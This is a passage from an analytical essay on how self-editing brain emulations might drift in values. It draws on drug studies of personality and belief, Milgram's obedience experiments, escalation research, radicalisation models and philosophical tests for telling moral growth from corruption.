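A placebo group is supposed to control for the effects of expectation, but people can usually tell whether they have taken psilocybin, and they may have strong hopes for it. In an early study by Roland Griffiths and colleagues, staff spent eight hours preparing each volunteer and told them that the session could increase their insight, according to *Long-lasting subjective effects of LSD in normal subjects*. More than half of the volunteers took part in religious or spiritual activities every day, so they might already have been inclined to value a mystical experience.

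Outside trials, people also choose whether to take the drug, and those who do may already be changing. *Personality changes following first-time psychedelic use in college students in Germany* (Volkmann, Seitz et al., 2026) followed Berlin students for a year and compared 102 who tried a psychedelic for the first time with 1,066 who never did. Openness rose by 0.19 standard deviations more among the first-time users, and conscientiousness fell by 0.20 more. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of traits tested.

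The first-time users had already tried more drugs when the study began, so Volkmann and colleagues also compared them with 24 students who had started using some other illegal drug. The differences almost disappeared. That might mean students who try any new drug are changing in similar ways, whatever the drug does, but a group of 24 is too small to show it. An emulation would have the same problem interpreting its own history. If the caseworker adopts an edit in the same month that she is losing interest in her friends, she can't easily tell whether the edit caused the loss or appealed to her because of it.

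### Changed beliefs and reported values

A person who becomes more open might still want the same things. Beliefs about the nature of reality are closer to a person's values. Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021), in *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, surveyed 866 people planning to attend a psychedelic ceremony, but their before-and-after comparison includes only 122 of them. On average, these people moved away from the view that everything is physical and towards ideas such as a separate spiritual realm or a mind in all things. The shift was 0.33 standard deviations after four weeks and 0.46 after six months, and was larger among first-time users.

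People who felt emotionally in step with the rest of the group tended to change more, and the size of this effect depended on how readily they generally conformed to their peers. The drug may therefore have loosened their beliefs while the group supplied new ones. Timmermann and colleagues couldn't check this because they didn't measure the beliefs of the other people at the ceremonies. If they are right about the group's influence, an emulation that loosened its own convictions would need to be careful about who was around at the time, which for the caseworker would mostly be her employer.

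To test the result under better conditions, Timmermann and colleagues used a trial that gave 59 people with depression psychological support and either two doses of psilocybin or six weeks of escitalopram, a common SSRI antidepressant. Only the psilocybin group moved away from physicalism. The difference between the groups was barely significant, even on a test only for a change in the expected direction. *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research* describes a later study by Nayak and colleagues that followed people over time and found little or no change in such beliefs.

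Political attitudes seem to change less. In *Effects of psychedelic use on authoritarian attitudes revisited*, Simonsson, Lyons and colleagues (2026) measured authoritarianism with questions such as whether schools should teach children to obey authority. They found no significant change after psychedelics in an online sample of 269 people, in 28 healthy volunteers, or in the same 59 depressed patients. Their participants started with low scores, so there was little room for them to fall. An earlier trial without a control group had found a decrease in authoritarianism.

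Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues did find a difference in values. Twelve weeks after the session, they asked volunteers how much their values had changed, on a scale from −2 to +2. Volunteers reported that their concern for others had risen by 0.53 in the low-dose group and 0.66 in the high-dose group, against 0.15 on placebo. But the groups did not differ on questionnaires about empathy and social responsibility, which they completed both before and after the session. Those questionnaires may have measured something slightly different from concern for others, or the volunteers may have been repeating what people commonly say about psilocybin.

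The button-pressing study showed that cocaine users can fail to notice a new desire. Kerr-Gaffney's volunteers may have made the opposite mistake and perceived a change that hadn't happened. So even an honest emulation could make either mistake about how an edit had affected its values. It would do better to answer the same questions before and after the edit than to judge the effect from memory.

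### Antidepressants and personality

People take antidepressants to feel less depressed, and rarely to change their personality. Tang, DeRubeis, Hollon and colleagues (2009), in *Personality Change During Depression Treatment*, gave 120 depressed patients the SSRI paroxetine, 60 a placebo and 60 cognitive therapy. They compared patients on paroxetine with patients on placebo whose depression had improved by the same amount. Neuroticism had changed 6.8 times as much in the paroxetine group, and extraversion 3.5 times as much. The drug therefore seems to change personality in a way that doesn't depend on relieving depression.

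Psychiatric drugs may affect healthy people too. In *Selective Alteration of Personality and Social Behavior by Serotonergic Intervention*, Knutson, Wolkowitz, Cole and colleagues (1998) gave 51 volunteers with no psychiatric illness either paroxetine or a placebo for four weeks. Those on paroxetine became less hostile, had fewer negative feelings and cooperated more with a partner on a puzzle. The study was small, but it measured behaviour as well as self-reports.

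Expectation complicates these results as well. In *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment*, Weiss, Ginige and colleagues (2023) examined personality in the 59 depressed patients. After six weeks, neuroticism had fallen by 0.63 points on a five-point scale with psilocybin and by 0.38 with escitalopram. Six months later, the falls were 0.47 and 0.46 among the 46 patients who still answered. The differences between the two treatments were not significant. Expectation made a difference only for escitalopram, although critics of psychedelic research had suggested that it inflates the results for psilocybin. Patients who had expected more from escitalopram changed more, and the researchers estimated that the change would not have been significant in patients who had expected nothing. The trial had no placebo group, so it can't show how much either drug did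 by itself. Tang's trial did have one, and its results make it hard to believe that expectation explains everything.

Weiss and colleagues also list emotional blunting among the common side effects of SSRIs. Someone who takes the drug to stop feeling miserable may find other feelings fainter too. This is close to the caseworker's third edit, which she made so that distress would stop interrupting her. But a patient who dislikes the blunting can remember feeling more and tell her doctor, while the caseworker might take the blunting as a sign that the edit is working.

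### A pill for tremor that leads to gambling

The clearest example of a drug changing what people want comes from Parkinson's disease. Patients take dopamine agonists, which imitate the missing dopamine, to move more easily, but these drugs also act on the system that Robinson and Berridge connect with wanting. Weintraub, Koester, Potenza and colleagues (2010), in *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease*, assessed 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada for compulsive gambling, buying, sexual behaviour and binge eating. Of those on a dopamine agonist, 17.1 per cent had at least one of these problems, compared with 6.9 per cent of those not taking one. Across all the patients, 5.0 per cent had a gambling problem and 5.7 per cent bought compulsively.

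Weintraub and colleagues saw each patient only once, and doctors hadn't chosen at random who got the drug, so other differences between the patients could explain part of the gap. But the problems tend to fade when patients stop taking the drug. Mamikonyan, Siderowf, Duda and colleagues (2008), in *Long-Term Follow-Up of Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease*, interviewed 15 affected patients more than two years later. All twelve who had stopped the agonist or greatly reduced it reported improvement, and ten of them no longer met the criteria for a disorder.

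In Alexander's thought experiment, Gandhi knows what each pill does, but the first patients to take dopamine agonists for stiffness and tremor had no warning that the drugs could change what they wanted. Doctors had prescribed some of these drugs for several years before they noticed the gambling. Many patients don't connect the two even afterwards, or are ashamed to mention it, so specialists advise doctors to ask a husband or wife as well. An emulation that lived alone, or that ran much faster than its human-speed friends, would have no one close enough to notice such a change.

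Most patients on the drugs did not develop a problem, though. If the agonists cause the whole gap, they affect about one patient in ten, and nobody can reliably predict which one. An emulation could test the edit on a copy to find out whether it would be affected, provided the copy lived with the edit long enough and had the opportunity to gamble.

### What people say they would change

Most people are more willing to change some things about themselves than others. Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, asked young, healthy people about drugs that would improve various traits. They were much more reluctant to take a drug for a trait they considered fundamental to who they are, such as social comfort, than for a less fundamental one, such as memory. Moral objections predicted whether people wanted such drugs to be legal, but not whether they would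 take them.

This reluctance looks like a natural defence against value drift, because a person who guards the traits that make her who she is would refuse the edits that matter most. Frankfurt's view would also lead us to expect it. But Riis and colleagues also found that the reluctance depends on how a drug is described. When an advertisement presented a drug as enabling people to be who they already were, instead of enhancing them, people became more interested in changing a fundamental trait and no longer preferred less fundamental changes.

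The pills in the study were imaginary and meant to improve traits, so the results are weak evidence about who would accept a loss. Still, the caseworker might well refuse an edit labelled "less empathy" and accept the same edit labelled "fewer interruptions", and a company selling edits would soon learn which label worked better.

### Agreeing to become someone else

An accurate label might still leave out what matters. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes experiences that teach a person something she could not have learned otherwise and also change what she cares about. Paul's example is becoming a vampire. Your vampire friends say that it's wonderful and that you can't understand it until you try it, but they are judging it as vampires, and you would have to decide as a human. Paul thinks that having a child is a real choice of this kind. A person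 can't decide by imagining how much she would value the result, since she doesn't know what it is like, and it isn't clear whether her present or her future preferences should count.

That is a problem for psychedelic therapy, because a patient who consents to a treatment is supposed to understand what it will do and judge whether it suits her values. Smith and Sisti (2021), in *Ethics and Ego Dissolution*, argue that doctors should give patients more information and discussion than they would for other psychiatric drugs, because psilocybin may change a patient's personality and outlook and the experience is hard to describe. Timmermann and colleagues suggest that researchers may have a duty to mention possible changes of belief when they ask for consent. Both proposals would help with the second of Paul's problems, the change in what a person cares about, but patients still wouldn't know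 beforehand what the experience is like.

Daniel Villiger replies in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable* that patients often know that their present state is bad, that they want to leave it, and that the treatment offers an effective way out. He argues that this is enough for them to make a choice that fits their values, even if they can't picture the experience. This seems right for someone with severe depression, but it applies less well to the caseworker, who is healthy when she makes her first edit and has much more to lose.

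Paul suggests that we can choose such an experience for the sake of discovery, to find out who we would become. But this doesn't help a person who cares little about discovery, and someone who valued it highly could use it to justify almost any edit. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew thinks that ordinary decision theory can handle such choices. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he argues that a person whose values will change should give some weight to the values of her past, present and future selves. The size of those weights would be crucial for an emulation. If all its selves counted equally and it expected to live for centuries after an edit, the values of the selves created by the edit could outweigh its present ones.

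Evidence from other people helps with Paul's first problem only to the extent that they resemble the person choosing, and an emulation's closest match is its own copy. The caseworker could give her copy the edit and ask what it was like, though the copy's approval alone wouldn't settle whether she should make the edit too. The weak results on openness and metaphysical belief also suggest that one dose of a psychedelic may transform people less than becoming a vampire does in Paul's example. If so, the consent problem for this treatment would be smaller than philosophers fear.

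### Where the comparison fails

Psilocybin leaves the body within a day, and someone on an antidepressant has to keep taking it. Each new dose is a chance to reconsider, and a person who does nothing goes back, more or less, to how she was. An edit, however, lasts until somebody removes it. If the caseworker stopped caring whether she kept her edit, she would stay edited, while a patient who stopped caring would forget her pills.

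Living brains also counteract some drugs. Someone who takes LSD several days in a row soon feels little effect, because the brain reduces the number of receptors the drug acts on. An emulation would have this protection only if its builders had included the processes behind it, and even then it could edit them out. But brains sometimes make a change hard to reverse. In *Dopamine Agonist Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson Disease*, Rabinak and Nirenberg (2010) found that 5 of 26 patients who reduced their dose of a dopamine agonist had withdrawal symptoms such as anxiety and panic, and all five had already developed a compulsive behaviour. An emulation could reverse a change without withdrawal by restoring an earlier snapshot of itself.

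Researchers can't compare a patient with a copy of her earlier self, so they depend on questionnaires and comparisons between groups of different people. An emulation could run its own trial by starting two copies from one snapshot, editing one, telling neither which it was, and giving both the same experiences for a year. Self-selection couldn't affect the result, because the copies would be identical at the start. Expectation could affect it only if the edited copy could feel the difference, as people on psilocybin do.

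The largest gap in the evidence is in long chains of chosen changes. The trials cover one drug, taken either as one or two strong doses or as a daily pill for several weeks. Researchers decide in advance what the participants will take, so no one picks her next drug because of what the last one did to her, the way the caseworker picks her edits. *Sustained effects of single doses of classical psychedelics in humans* summarises the closest evidence, a ten-year follow-up of 247 people who had taken LSD. Only the 23 per cent who later took LSD again showed positive changes in personality. Repeated use may have changed them, or people who were already changing may have wanted more. Timmermann and colleagues found that people who had taken psychedelics more times held less physicalist beliefs, but the link was weak and the causation could run in either direction.

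Small effects would matter more over a series of edits than they do in a single trial. If each edit lowered a person's concern for others by 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the changes in the Berlin students, ten edits would leave an average person less concerned for others than about 98 per cent of the population. This assumes that the effects simply add up, which nobody has tested. A trial with 30 people in each group would probably miss the effect of any single edit.

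## How do ordinary people come to accept extreme acts in small steps?

Drug trials usually stop after one or two steps, so they can't show where a long series leads. Psychologists have studied longer series, in which people gave stronger electric shocks, told bigger lies, put more money into failing projects or joined violent groups. None of these people edited their own brains, and most of the studies measured what they did rather than what they valued. But the studies show how often someone who takes one small step goes on to the next.

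### Fifteen volts at a time

The psychologist Stanley Milgram ran the best-known series of experiments on this question at Yale in the early 1960s, starting with Milgram (1963). Volunteers thought they were helping with a study of memory. Each had to give a man in the next room an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time on a machine with 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake, but the volunteers heard him protest and later fall silent. When a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set prompts, from "Please continue" to a claim that the volunteer had no choice. Uzelac and Yang report in *Obedience to Authority* that 65 per cent of volunteers in the baseline version went on to 450 volts.

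Each switch on Milgram's shock generator added 15 volts, so the second shock was twice as strong as the first, but the thirtieth was only about 3 per cent stronger than the twenty-ninth. In *Another Look at the Milgram Obedience Studies* (1981), S. J. Gilbert argued that this gradation accounted for much of the obedience. Anyone who wanted to stop at 300 volts had to explain, at least to himself, why 300 was wrong when 285 had been acceptable a minute earlier.

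Gilbert's idea is plausible but has little direct support. Thirty-five years later, Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb tested it by asking people to give 150 volts straight away, and the results didn't confirm it. *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim* (Grzyb and Doliński, 2017) still describes it as undemonstrated. But recent studies stop at 150 volts for ethical reasons, so nobody knows how many people would give 450 volts if asked to at the start.

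Milgram's variations show that small steps aren't enough by themselves. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of the experiment with 740 volunteers, of whom 43.6 per cent went to the maximum shock. The versions used the same graded switches, yet the share who reached the maximum ranged from none to 92.5 per cent, depending on factors such as how close the volunteer was to the victim and how firmly the experimenter gave directions. In another version, where volunteers could choose the strength of each shock themselves, only 2.5 per cent went to the maximum.

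An emulation that edits itself in private is most like the volunteers in that last version, because it can proceed in small steps and nobody is telling it to take them. If people are any guide, it would usually stop early. But the caseworker expects each edit to make her better at her job, whereas Milgram's volunteers gained nothing from giving a stronger shock.

The experimenter's presence seems to have mattered partly because volunteers had to defy him to his face to stop. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, cite an analysis that compared versions of Milgram's experiment where volunteers could stop without a confrontation with versions where they couldn't. On average, 11.25 per cent of volunteers finished the first kind and 54.61 per cent finished the second. Other psychologists think that volunteers went on because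 they believed in the science. Grzyb and Dolinski doubt this, because people obeyed just as much when experimenters described the study as commercial market research. An emulation alone would have nobody to defy, but it might well believe in what it was doing, just as the caseworker thinks that every edit helps the applicants.

Nobody has retracted Milgram's work, and partial replications have found similar obedience up to 150 volts. In Jerry Burger's American replication, 70 per cent of volunteers were willing to go further, compared with 82.5 per cent in Milgram's comparable version. In Grzyb and Doliński's, 35 out of 40 obeyed to the end of the shortened series. But *Manufacturing Pessimism* (Lönnqvist, 2026) uses archives to argue that Milgram adjusted his procedure until it produced high obedience, then played down the people who resisted. Many volunteers also doubted that the shocks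 were real. Perry (2019) found that in 18 of 23 versions, volunteers who fully believed in the shocks gave weaker ones on average than those who didn't. So the 65 per cent figure probably overstates how many people would knowingly torture a stranger.

### Small requests, failing projects and growing lies

*Compliance without Pressure* (Freedman and Fraser, 1966) gave psychologists the phrase "foot in the door" and reported two experiments. In the first, Californian housewives answered a few questions about soap by telephone. Three days later, 53 per cent of them agreed to let a team of men spend two hours going through their cupboards, compared with 22 per cent of those who hadn't had the first call. In the second, a researcher asked householders to put a large, ugly road-safety sign on their front lawn. Fewer than 17 per cent of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared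 with 76 per cent of those who had already accepted a tiny sign about safe driving from someone else.

Later experiments found a much smaller effect. Beaman and colleagues pooled the research in *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (1983) and found that the effect was weak and that nearly half of the studies showed no effect or the opposite one. Freedman and Fraser's explanation may still apply to an emulation. They suggested that people who agree to a small request start to see themselves as the sort of person who does such things. After her first edit, the caseworker might start to see herself as someone who fixes her moods by editing them.

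People may also continue because they have already started. In Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), 240 business students played a company executive investing research money in one of two divisions. They then learned how that division had done and divided another $20 million between the two. Students who had chosen a division that did badly gave it about $13 million of the new money. Students whose division had done well, or who had taken over after somebody else's choice, gave the division between $8 million and $10 million.

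Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek repeated Staw's experiment three times and ran four related ones for *Escalation Bias: Does It Extend to Marketing?* (1993). They found little sign of the effect among their 365 participants. But Sleesman and colleagues' *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), a meta-analysis of three decades of research, found that people tend to invest more in a failing course of action if they were responsible for starting it. The tendency is probably real but weaker than in Staw's experiment.

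In *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty* (Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2016), volunteers looked at pictures of jars of pennies and advised a partner how much money was in each. In some rounds they earned more if the partner guessed wrongly. When lying paid them, they lied more as the rounds went on. Among the volunteers whose brains were scanned, activity in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, fell as they went on lying, and a larger fall predicted a bigger increase in lying on the next round.

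Dan Ariely, a co-author of the 2016 study, also co-wrote a 2012 paper on honesty that its journal retracted in 2021 because it contained fabricated data. He denied fabricating the data. The 2016 study was a separate experiment, and its public archive copy carries no retraction notice. Other experiments have had mixed results. In *Modulation of incentivized dishonesty by disgust facial expressions* (2015), 49 people reported their own dice rolls for money, and the average report rose from 3.86 in the first half to 4.08 in the second, compared with the 3.5 expected from honest reports. *Cognitive load promotes honesty* (2022) found, if anything, a decline in lying over time. It suggests this may be because it paid people for every correct round, whereas Garrett and colleagues paid them for one round chosen at random.

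### Staircases and pyramids

Fathali Moghaddam's *The Staircase to Terrorism* (2005) describes the path to terrorism as a climb through a building with a ground floor and five floors above it. Almost everyone stays on the ground floor, including most people who feel society treats them unfairly. Some climb to the first floor to look for a remedy. Those who find none may go to the second, where they learn to blame an outside enemy, and then to the third, where they adopt a morality that excuses violence. On the fourth they join an organisation that divides the world into us and them, and on the fifth a very few learn to overcome their reluctance to kill. Moghaddam thinks people see fewer choices the higher they go.

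There is little evidence that people climb the floors of Moghaddam's staircase in order, though the model resembles Gandhi's slide with a political motive. Lygre and colleagues screened 2,564 publications for *Terrorism as a Process* (2011) and analysed 38 closely. These supported most of the psychological processes that Moghaddam places on the floors, but not the transitions between floors. Feeling unfairly treated and seeing the world as us against them may both contribute to terrorism without one leading to the other.

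Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, in *Understanding Political Radicalization* (2017), describe one pyramid for opinion and another for action. The opinion pyramid rises from people with no interest in a cause, through sympathisers and people who justify violence, to those who feel a personal duty to take part. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists and illegal ones, to terrorists. People can skip levels or move down in either pyramid, and the great majority of those with extreme opinions never do anything violent. Some terrorists had no extreme opinions when they started, and joined for revenge, for excitement, or because someone they loved was already a member. McCauley and Moskalenko count a slow slide through small acts as only one of several routes into violence.

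An emulation might have the same gap between opinion and action, which is another reason to watch what the caseworker does after her edits and not only ask what she believes.

### Justifying what one has already done

People sometimes change their opinion of an act because they have done it. According to cognitive dissonance theory, they do this to relieve the discomfort of having acted against their own views. In the standard test, people write an essay arguing for something they oppose, and the theory predicts that those who felt free to refuse will change their minds more. Vaidis and colleagues (2024) ran this test in 39 laboratories with nearly 4,900 people and found no such difference, though writing the essay did shift people's opinions compared with writing a neutral one. Sleegers (2024), in *When replication fails*, a reply to critics of the replication, agrees that it doesn't disprove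 the theory. The evidence that arguing for a view changes people's opinions is therefore stronger than the evidence about why it does.

An emulation editing itself alone would face this problem too, perhaps more than most people, because it couldn't blame an experimenter for its choices. It would also have to explain each edit to itself, which is a little like writing the essay. A copy made before an edit would have nothing to justify, but copies made afterward would inherit the justification and find it convincing when they heard it from one another.

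### A moving sense of what is normal

Each shock in Milgram's experiment seemed normal because it was so similar to the one before. There is some evidence that volunteers also attended less to the victim as they went on. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments*, reports on a study by David Kaposi and David Sumeghy of 136 of the original recordings. Volunteers were supposed to read out a question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. Those who went to 450 volts skipped or botched at least one of these steps in 48.4 per cent of their shock sequences. Those who eventually quit did so in 30.6 per cent of theirs before quitting. The most common fault among those who went to 450 volts was reading the next question over the victim's screams, which made it impossible for him to answer and so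 guaranteed another shock.

The recordings don't show whether volunteers did this out of panic or to avoid hearing him. Either way, they kept doing the harmful part of the job and dropped the part that kept them in touch with the person they were harming. The caseworker's third edit has a similar effect, since it removes the distress that used to interrupt her.

This is probably the mechanism that would most strongly affect an emulation on its own. Garrett's volunteers had to wait for their discomfort to fade, but an emulation could turn it down immediately. If it ran at high speed, it would also have few other people to compare itself with. Copies could help if they edited themselves separately, but could make the problem worse if they edited themselves together. If an office of caseworkers all made the same edit on the same morning, none would look strange to the others.

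### Company that agrees

In one version of Milgram's experiment, two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to go on, and according to Scientific American, fewer than 20 per cent of the real volunteers continued to the end. A single refusal may not be enough, since in Burger's replication, volunteers who saw one person refuse went on as often as those who didn't. Members of violent groups often lose touch with outsiders who might refuse or argue, and then hear only from people who have gone as far as they have.

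An emulation alone would have no group urging it on, but it would also see nobody refuse. The company of its own copies could easily be worse than being alone. Suppose the caseworker asks ten friends about an edit, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of noticing what is wrong with it. There is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them notices. If she asks ten identical copies instead, they share her blind spots, so the chance stays close to 10 per cent, and when they miss the problem, all ten tell her that the edit is fine.

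Similarity can also make people more careful with each other. In *The Power of Situation, or Why We Yield to Authority*, Sankowska-Nazarewicz's interview with Grzyb, he describes a version of the experiment in which the experimenter told volunteers that they and the learner had given almost identical answers to a political questionnaire. About half then refused to continue. Copies might therefore refuse to hurt one another even under pressure. But this would protect the caseworker only if her copies recognized that the edit was harming her, despite their own reasons for wanting it.

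### The price of going back

Milgram's volunteers couldn't stop giving shocks without implying that the last one had also been wrong. An emulation that edits itself in private avoids this embarrassment because it can restore yesterday's snapshot and tell no one. In this respect, it should find it easier than a person does to admit a mistake.

But restoring a snapshot also erases everything since it was taken, so the longer the caseworker waits, the more she loses by undoing the edit, even if pride plays no part. After a year, she would be giving up new skills and friends, whereas Staw's students had only imaginary money at stake.

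Copies would also make it harder to admit that an edit was a mistake. If one copy decided that it was, it would be implying that all the others should give up a year too, so they would have good reason to look for faults in its argument.

### People who stop

More than half of the 740 volunteers in Haslam and colleagues' analysis stopped before the end, although someone in authority was usually telling them to continue. They dropped out unevenly. In the version of the experiment that Burger replicated, 7 of the 40 volunteers stopped at or before 150 volts, a third of the way through the switches, when the learner first demanded to be let out. Another 7 stopped over the remaining two thirds, and 26 went on to 450 volts. The learner's demand gave volunteers a reason to stop that another 15 volts hadn't. Nobody protests when a value weakens, so an emulation losing one of its values might get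 no such signal.

Grzyb and Doliński tested about 700 people in 15 versions of the experiment over nearly a decade, but personality tests didn't help them predict who would stop. After talking to participants, Grzyb had the impression that those who quit early had stood up to somebody before, such as local bullies. The British Psychological Society reports that in Burger's study, people who felt personally responsible were more likely to stop, but people who voiced concern for the learner were not. An emulation that edits itself alone ought to feel responsible for its edits. But its present version could think that an earlier version had made the important decision.

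Some people turn back after going much further. For *Why They Leave* (2017), Altier, Boyle, Shortland and Horgan analysed 87 autobiographical accounts by people involved in terrorism. The writers more often said they left because of problems inside the group, such as disillusionment with its leaders or methods, than because of the attractions of life outside. Memoir writers aren't typical, but their accounts suggest that unpleasant feelings often start the process of leaving. An emulation could edit out its disillusionment before acting on it, as the caseworker edited out her boredom.

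Most people's tendency to stop is also less reassuring when minds can be copied. Suppose an employer runs forty emulations that can choose their own edits, and one of them removes everything that slows it down. That is 2.5 per cent, the same proportion as in Milgram's free-choice version. If that emulation gets through the most appeals, the employer can replace the other thirty-nine with copies of it.

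## How can corrupted values be told from moral growth?

The later self isn't a safe judge of whether its values were corrupted or improved, because people judge a change in their values by the values they have now, and so nearly always approve. If the employer who replaced thirty-nine emulations with copies of the fortieth asked the copies whether they minded having lost whatever slowed the original down, they would sincerely say no. A slaveholder who became an abolitionist also wouldn't want his old values back. The earlier self isn't a safe judge either, because the slaveholder would once have despised the abolitionist he became.

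### Changes that look like discoveries

In 2014 the psychologists Newman, Bloom and Knobe reported that when people see somebody change for the better, they tend to think the change brought out the person's "true self". Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the 2014 studies with 803 Americans. In one, volunteers read about people who had changed for the better or the worse, for example as parents or in their attitude to ethnic minorities. They then said whether each change came from the person's true self, from a surface self learned from society, or from neither. On average, they said that 2.72 out of four good changes came from the true self, compared with 2.14 out of four bad ones.

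In the other study the changes had a political slant, such as an atheist becoming religious or a sexist coming to believe in equality. Volunteers rated on a nine-point scale how far each change showed a person's true self emerging. Liberals gave liberal changes an average of 6.11 and conservative changes 4.89. Conservatives gave conservative changes 6.63 and liberal changes 5.57. Two observers with different politics could therefore disagree about whether the same change brought out a person's true self.

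The volunteers read short stories about strangers and traced even the bad changes to the true self about half the time, so the effect is only a tendency. An emulation would be judging itself, and would presumably like its new values. The caseworker could easily come to think that her third edit had brought out the calm professional she had always been. *The True Self. Critique, Nature, and Method* discusses how people's idea of their true self depends on what they value. An edit that changes her values will probably also change her idea of her true self, and she can't then use that idea to check the edit.

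### Four changed people and five tests

Four cases help in comparing ways to tell moral growth from corruption. A slaveholder reads what escaped slaves have written, argues about it for years, then frees his slaves and campaigns for abolition. A woman takes psilocybin at a ceremony, comes away believing that everything has a mind, and reorganises her life around that belief. Gandhi takes all hundred of Alexander's pills. A young man goes to a meeting with a friend, and two years later he believes that killing for the movement is his duty.

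Most people today would call the slaveholder's change growth and the changes in Gandhi and the recruit corruption, but would be unsure about the convert. A good test should agree with the first three judgements and help decide the convert's case.

One test is whether the earlier self would approve. Gandhi with his full reluctance to kill would be appalled by Gandhi with none, and the recruit at eighteen would probably be appalled by what he became, so both changes count as corruption. But by the same test, so does the abolitionist's. The convert is harder to classify, since she went to the ceremony hoping for some insight but might have laughed at the one she got. The first version must also judge the whole change, because if each version judges only the next step, all hundred of Gandhi's steps pass.

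The later self's approval is much weaker evidence, because all four people would give it. A later self can also be wrong about what has changed, as Kerr-Gaffney's volunteers may have been after taking psilocybin. Regret is more informative than approval because the later self has strong reasons not to feel it. Some people leave violent movements in disgust, but few abolitionists went back to supporting slavery.

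A third approach ignores both selves' opinions and examines how the change came about. The process is sound if the person was informed and uncoerced, if the change responded to reasons, and if she could have reversed it. The slaveholder's change meets these conditions well. The recruit's usually meets them poorly, since the movement controls what he hears and makes leaving dangerous. The convert chose freely but couldn't have known what the experience would be like (the problem of transformative experience), and the change came partly from a drug rather than from reasons.

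Gandhi is a hard case for a test based on responsiveness to reasons. Nobody deceives or forces him, and he takes each pill because he can save lives with the money he is paid. But the pill would lower his reluctance to kill whether or not killing had become any less wrong, so the change itself does not respond to reasons. The test therefore has to cover the change as well as the decision to accept it. Even then, it would still make mistakes, such as rejecting a slaveholder who turned against slavery overnight because of a fever, or passing a recruit who read widely, argued with everybody and talked himself into murder.

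Reversibility also means less for an emulation than it seems. A snapshot makes nearly any edit reversible, but a Gandhi who had edited away all his reluctance to kill wouldn't want to go back. Someone else would need the power to reverse the edit, which raises the question of who should judge.

An emulation could also start many copies from one snapshot and see whether they ended up with the same values. This test works for the recruit, because few of the copies would join a violent movement if they lived in different towns. But if copies of the slaveholder lived in different slaveholding towns, most would probably keep their slaves, and a copy who became an abolitionist would be the exception. Gandhi's copies would all end up with the same values if they were offered the same pills. Agreement between copies is good evidence only when they have faced different pressures, and even then they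 share the blind spots they started with.

The last test is whether the new values are good by some outside standard. By present-day morality, the abolitionist passes, while Gandhi and the recruit fail. The convert neither passes nor fails unless her beliefs make her treat people better or worse.

| Test | Slaveholder | Convert | Gandhi at zero | Recruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier self approves of the whole change | corruption (wrong) | unclear | corruption | corruption |
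| Later self approves | growth | growth | growth (wrong) | growth (wrong) |
| Sound process | growth | doubtful | corruption, if the test covers the pill | usually corruption |
| Copies converge | corruption (wrong) | probably corruption | growth (wrong), if all get the offer | corruption |
| Good by today's standard | growth | no verdict | corruption | corruption |

Applying the outside standard gives the right answer in the three clear cases only because we used that same standard to decide they were clear. The slaveholder had been corrupted by his neighbours' standard. People also can't use this test to recognise growth beyond their own morality, which an emulation with centuries to think might achieve.

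For an emulation, it is probably most useful to examine how its values changed. An emulation could keep a complete record of its edits, and people who disagree about values can still agree that a label was false or that an employer was threatening to switch somebody off. The caseworker would do badly in such a review. She chose her edits freely, but she didn't know what the second would do to her friendships, and the third weakened her response to the applicants, although their needs hadn't changed.

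### Adjusting principles and judgements to each other

Trying out tests on cases and letting each correct the other is a method that the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Alexander gives an example in *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium*. Bob thinks that a homeless man who steals $1,000 deserves ten years in prison. Later, having forgotten this, he says that a hedge fund manager who steals $1 million deserves five. If someone shows him both answers, he will probably decide that he was prejudiced and change at least one of them, because he cares more about fairness than about either number. But consistency alone doesn't determine which number he should change.

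The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow and a wide version of the method. In the narrow version, a person finds principles that fit her existing judgements and revises the few judgements that don't fit. In the wide version, which Rawls preferred, she considers as many rival principles, arguments and scientific theories as she can, and she may revise any of her beliefs. She might end up a Marxist or a follower of Nietzsche. Under the wide version, the slaveholder could therefore change his mind completely, and the change would count as justified if he had considered the arguments on both sides.

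Rawls wanted to start only from judgements that people make when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain or lose. The caseworker fails the last condition whenever her job depends on an edit. Rawls also proposed leaving out hesitant judgements, which critics think could backfire. Someone with far-right views might feel a faint, uncertain pull towards equality, and discarding it would remove what could have corrected him. A slaveholder's unease about slavery would probably also be uncertain at first.

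Critics also object that reflective equilibrium can make terrible views coherent. A person who starts with an unshakeable belief in killing at random might still hold it after considering everything. Defenders compare him to a scientist who is committed to creationism and goes through the motions of research, and they don't think such a person's failure discredits the method. That defence is fair, but it means that reaching an equilibrium doesn't show that a mind has grown. An emulation could also reach one by editing whichever judgements were in the way.

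Rawls accepted that the course of a person's reflection might affect the conclusions she reaches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 study in which the order and wording of moral problems influenced professional philosophers' judgments, and neither expertise nor reflection reduced the effect.

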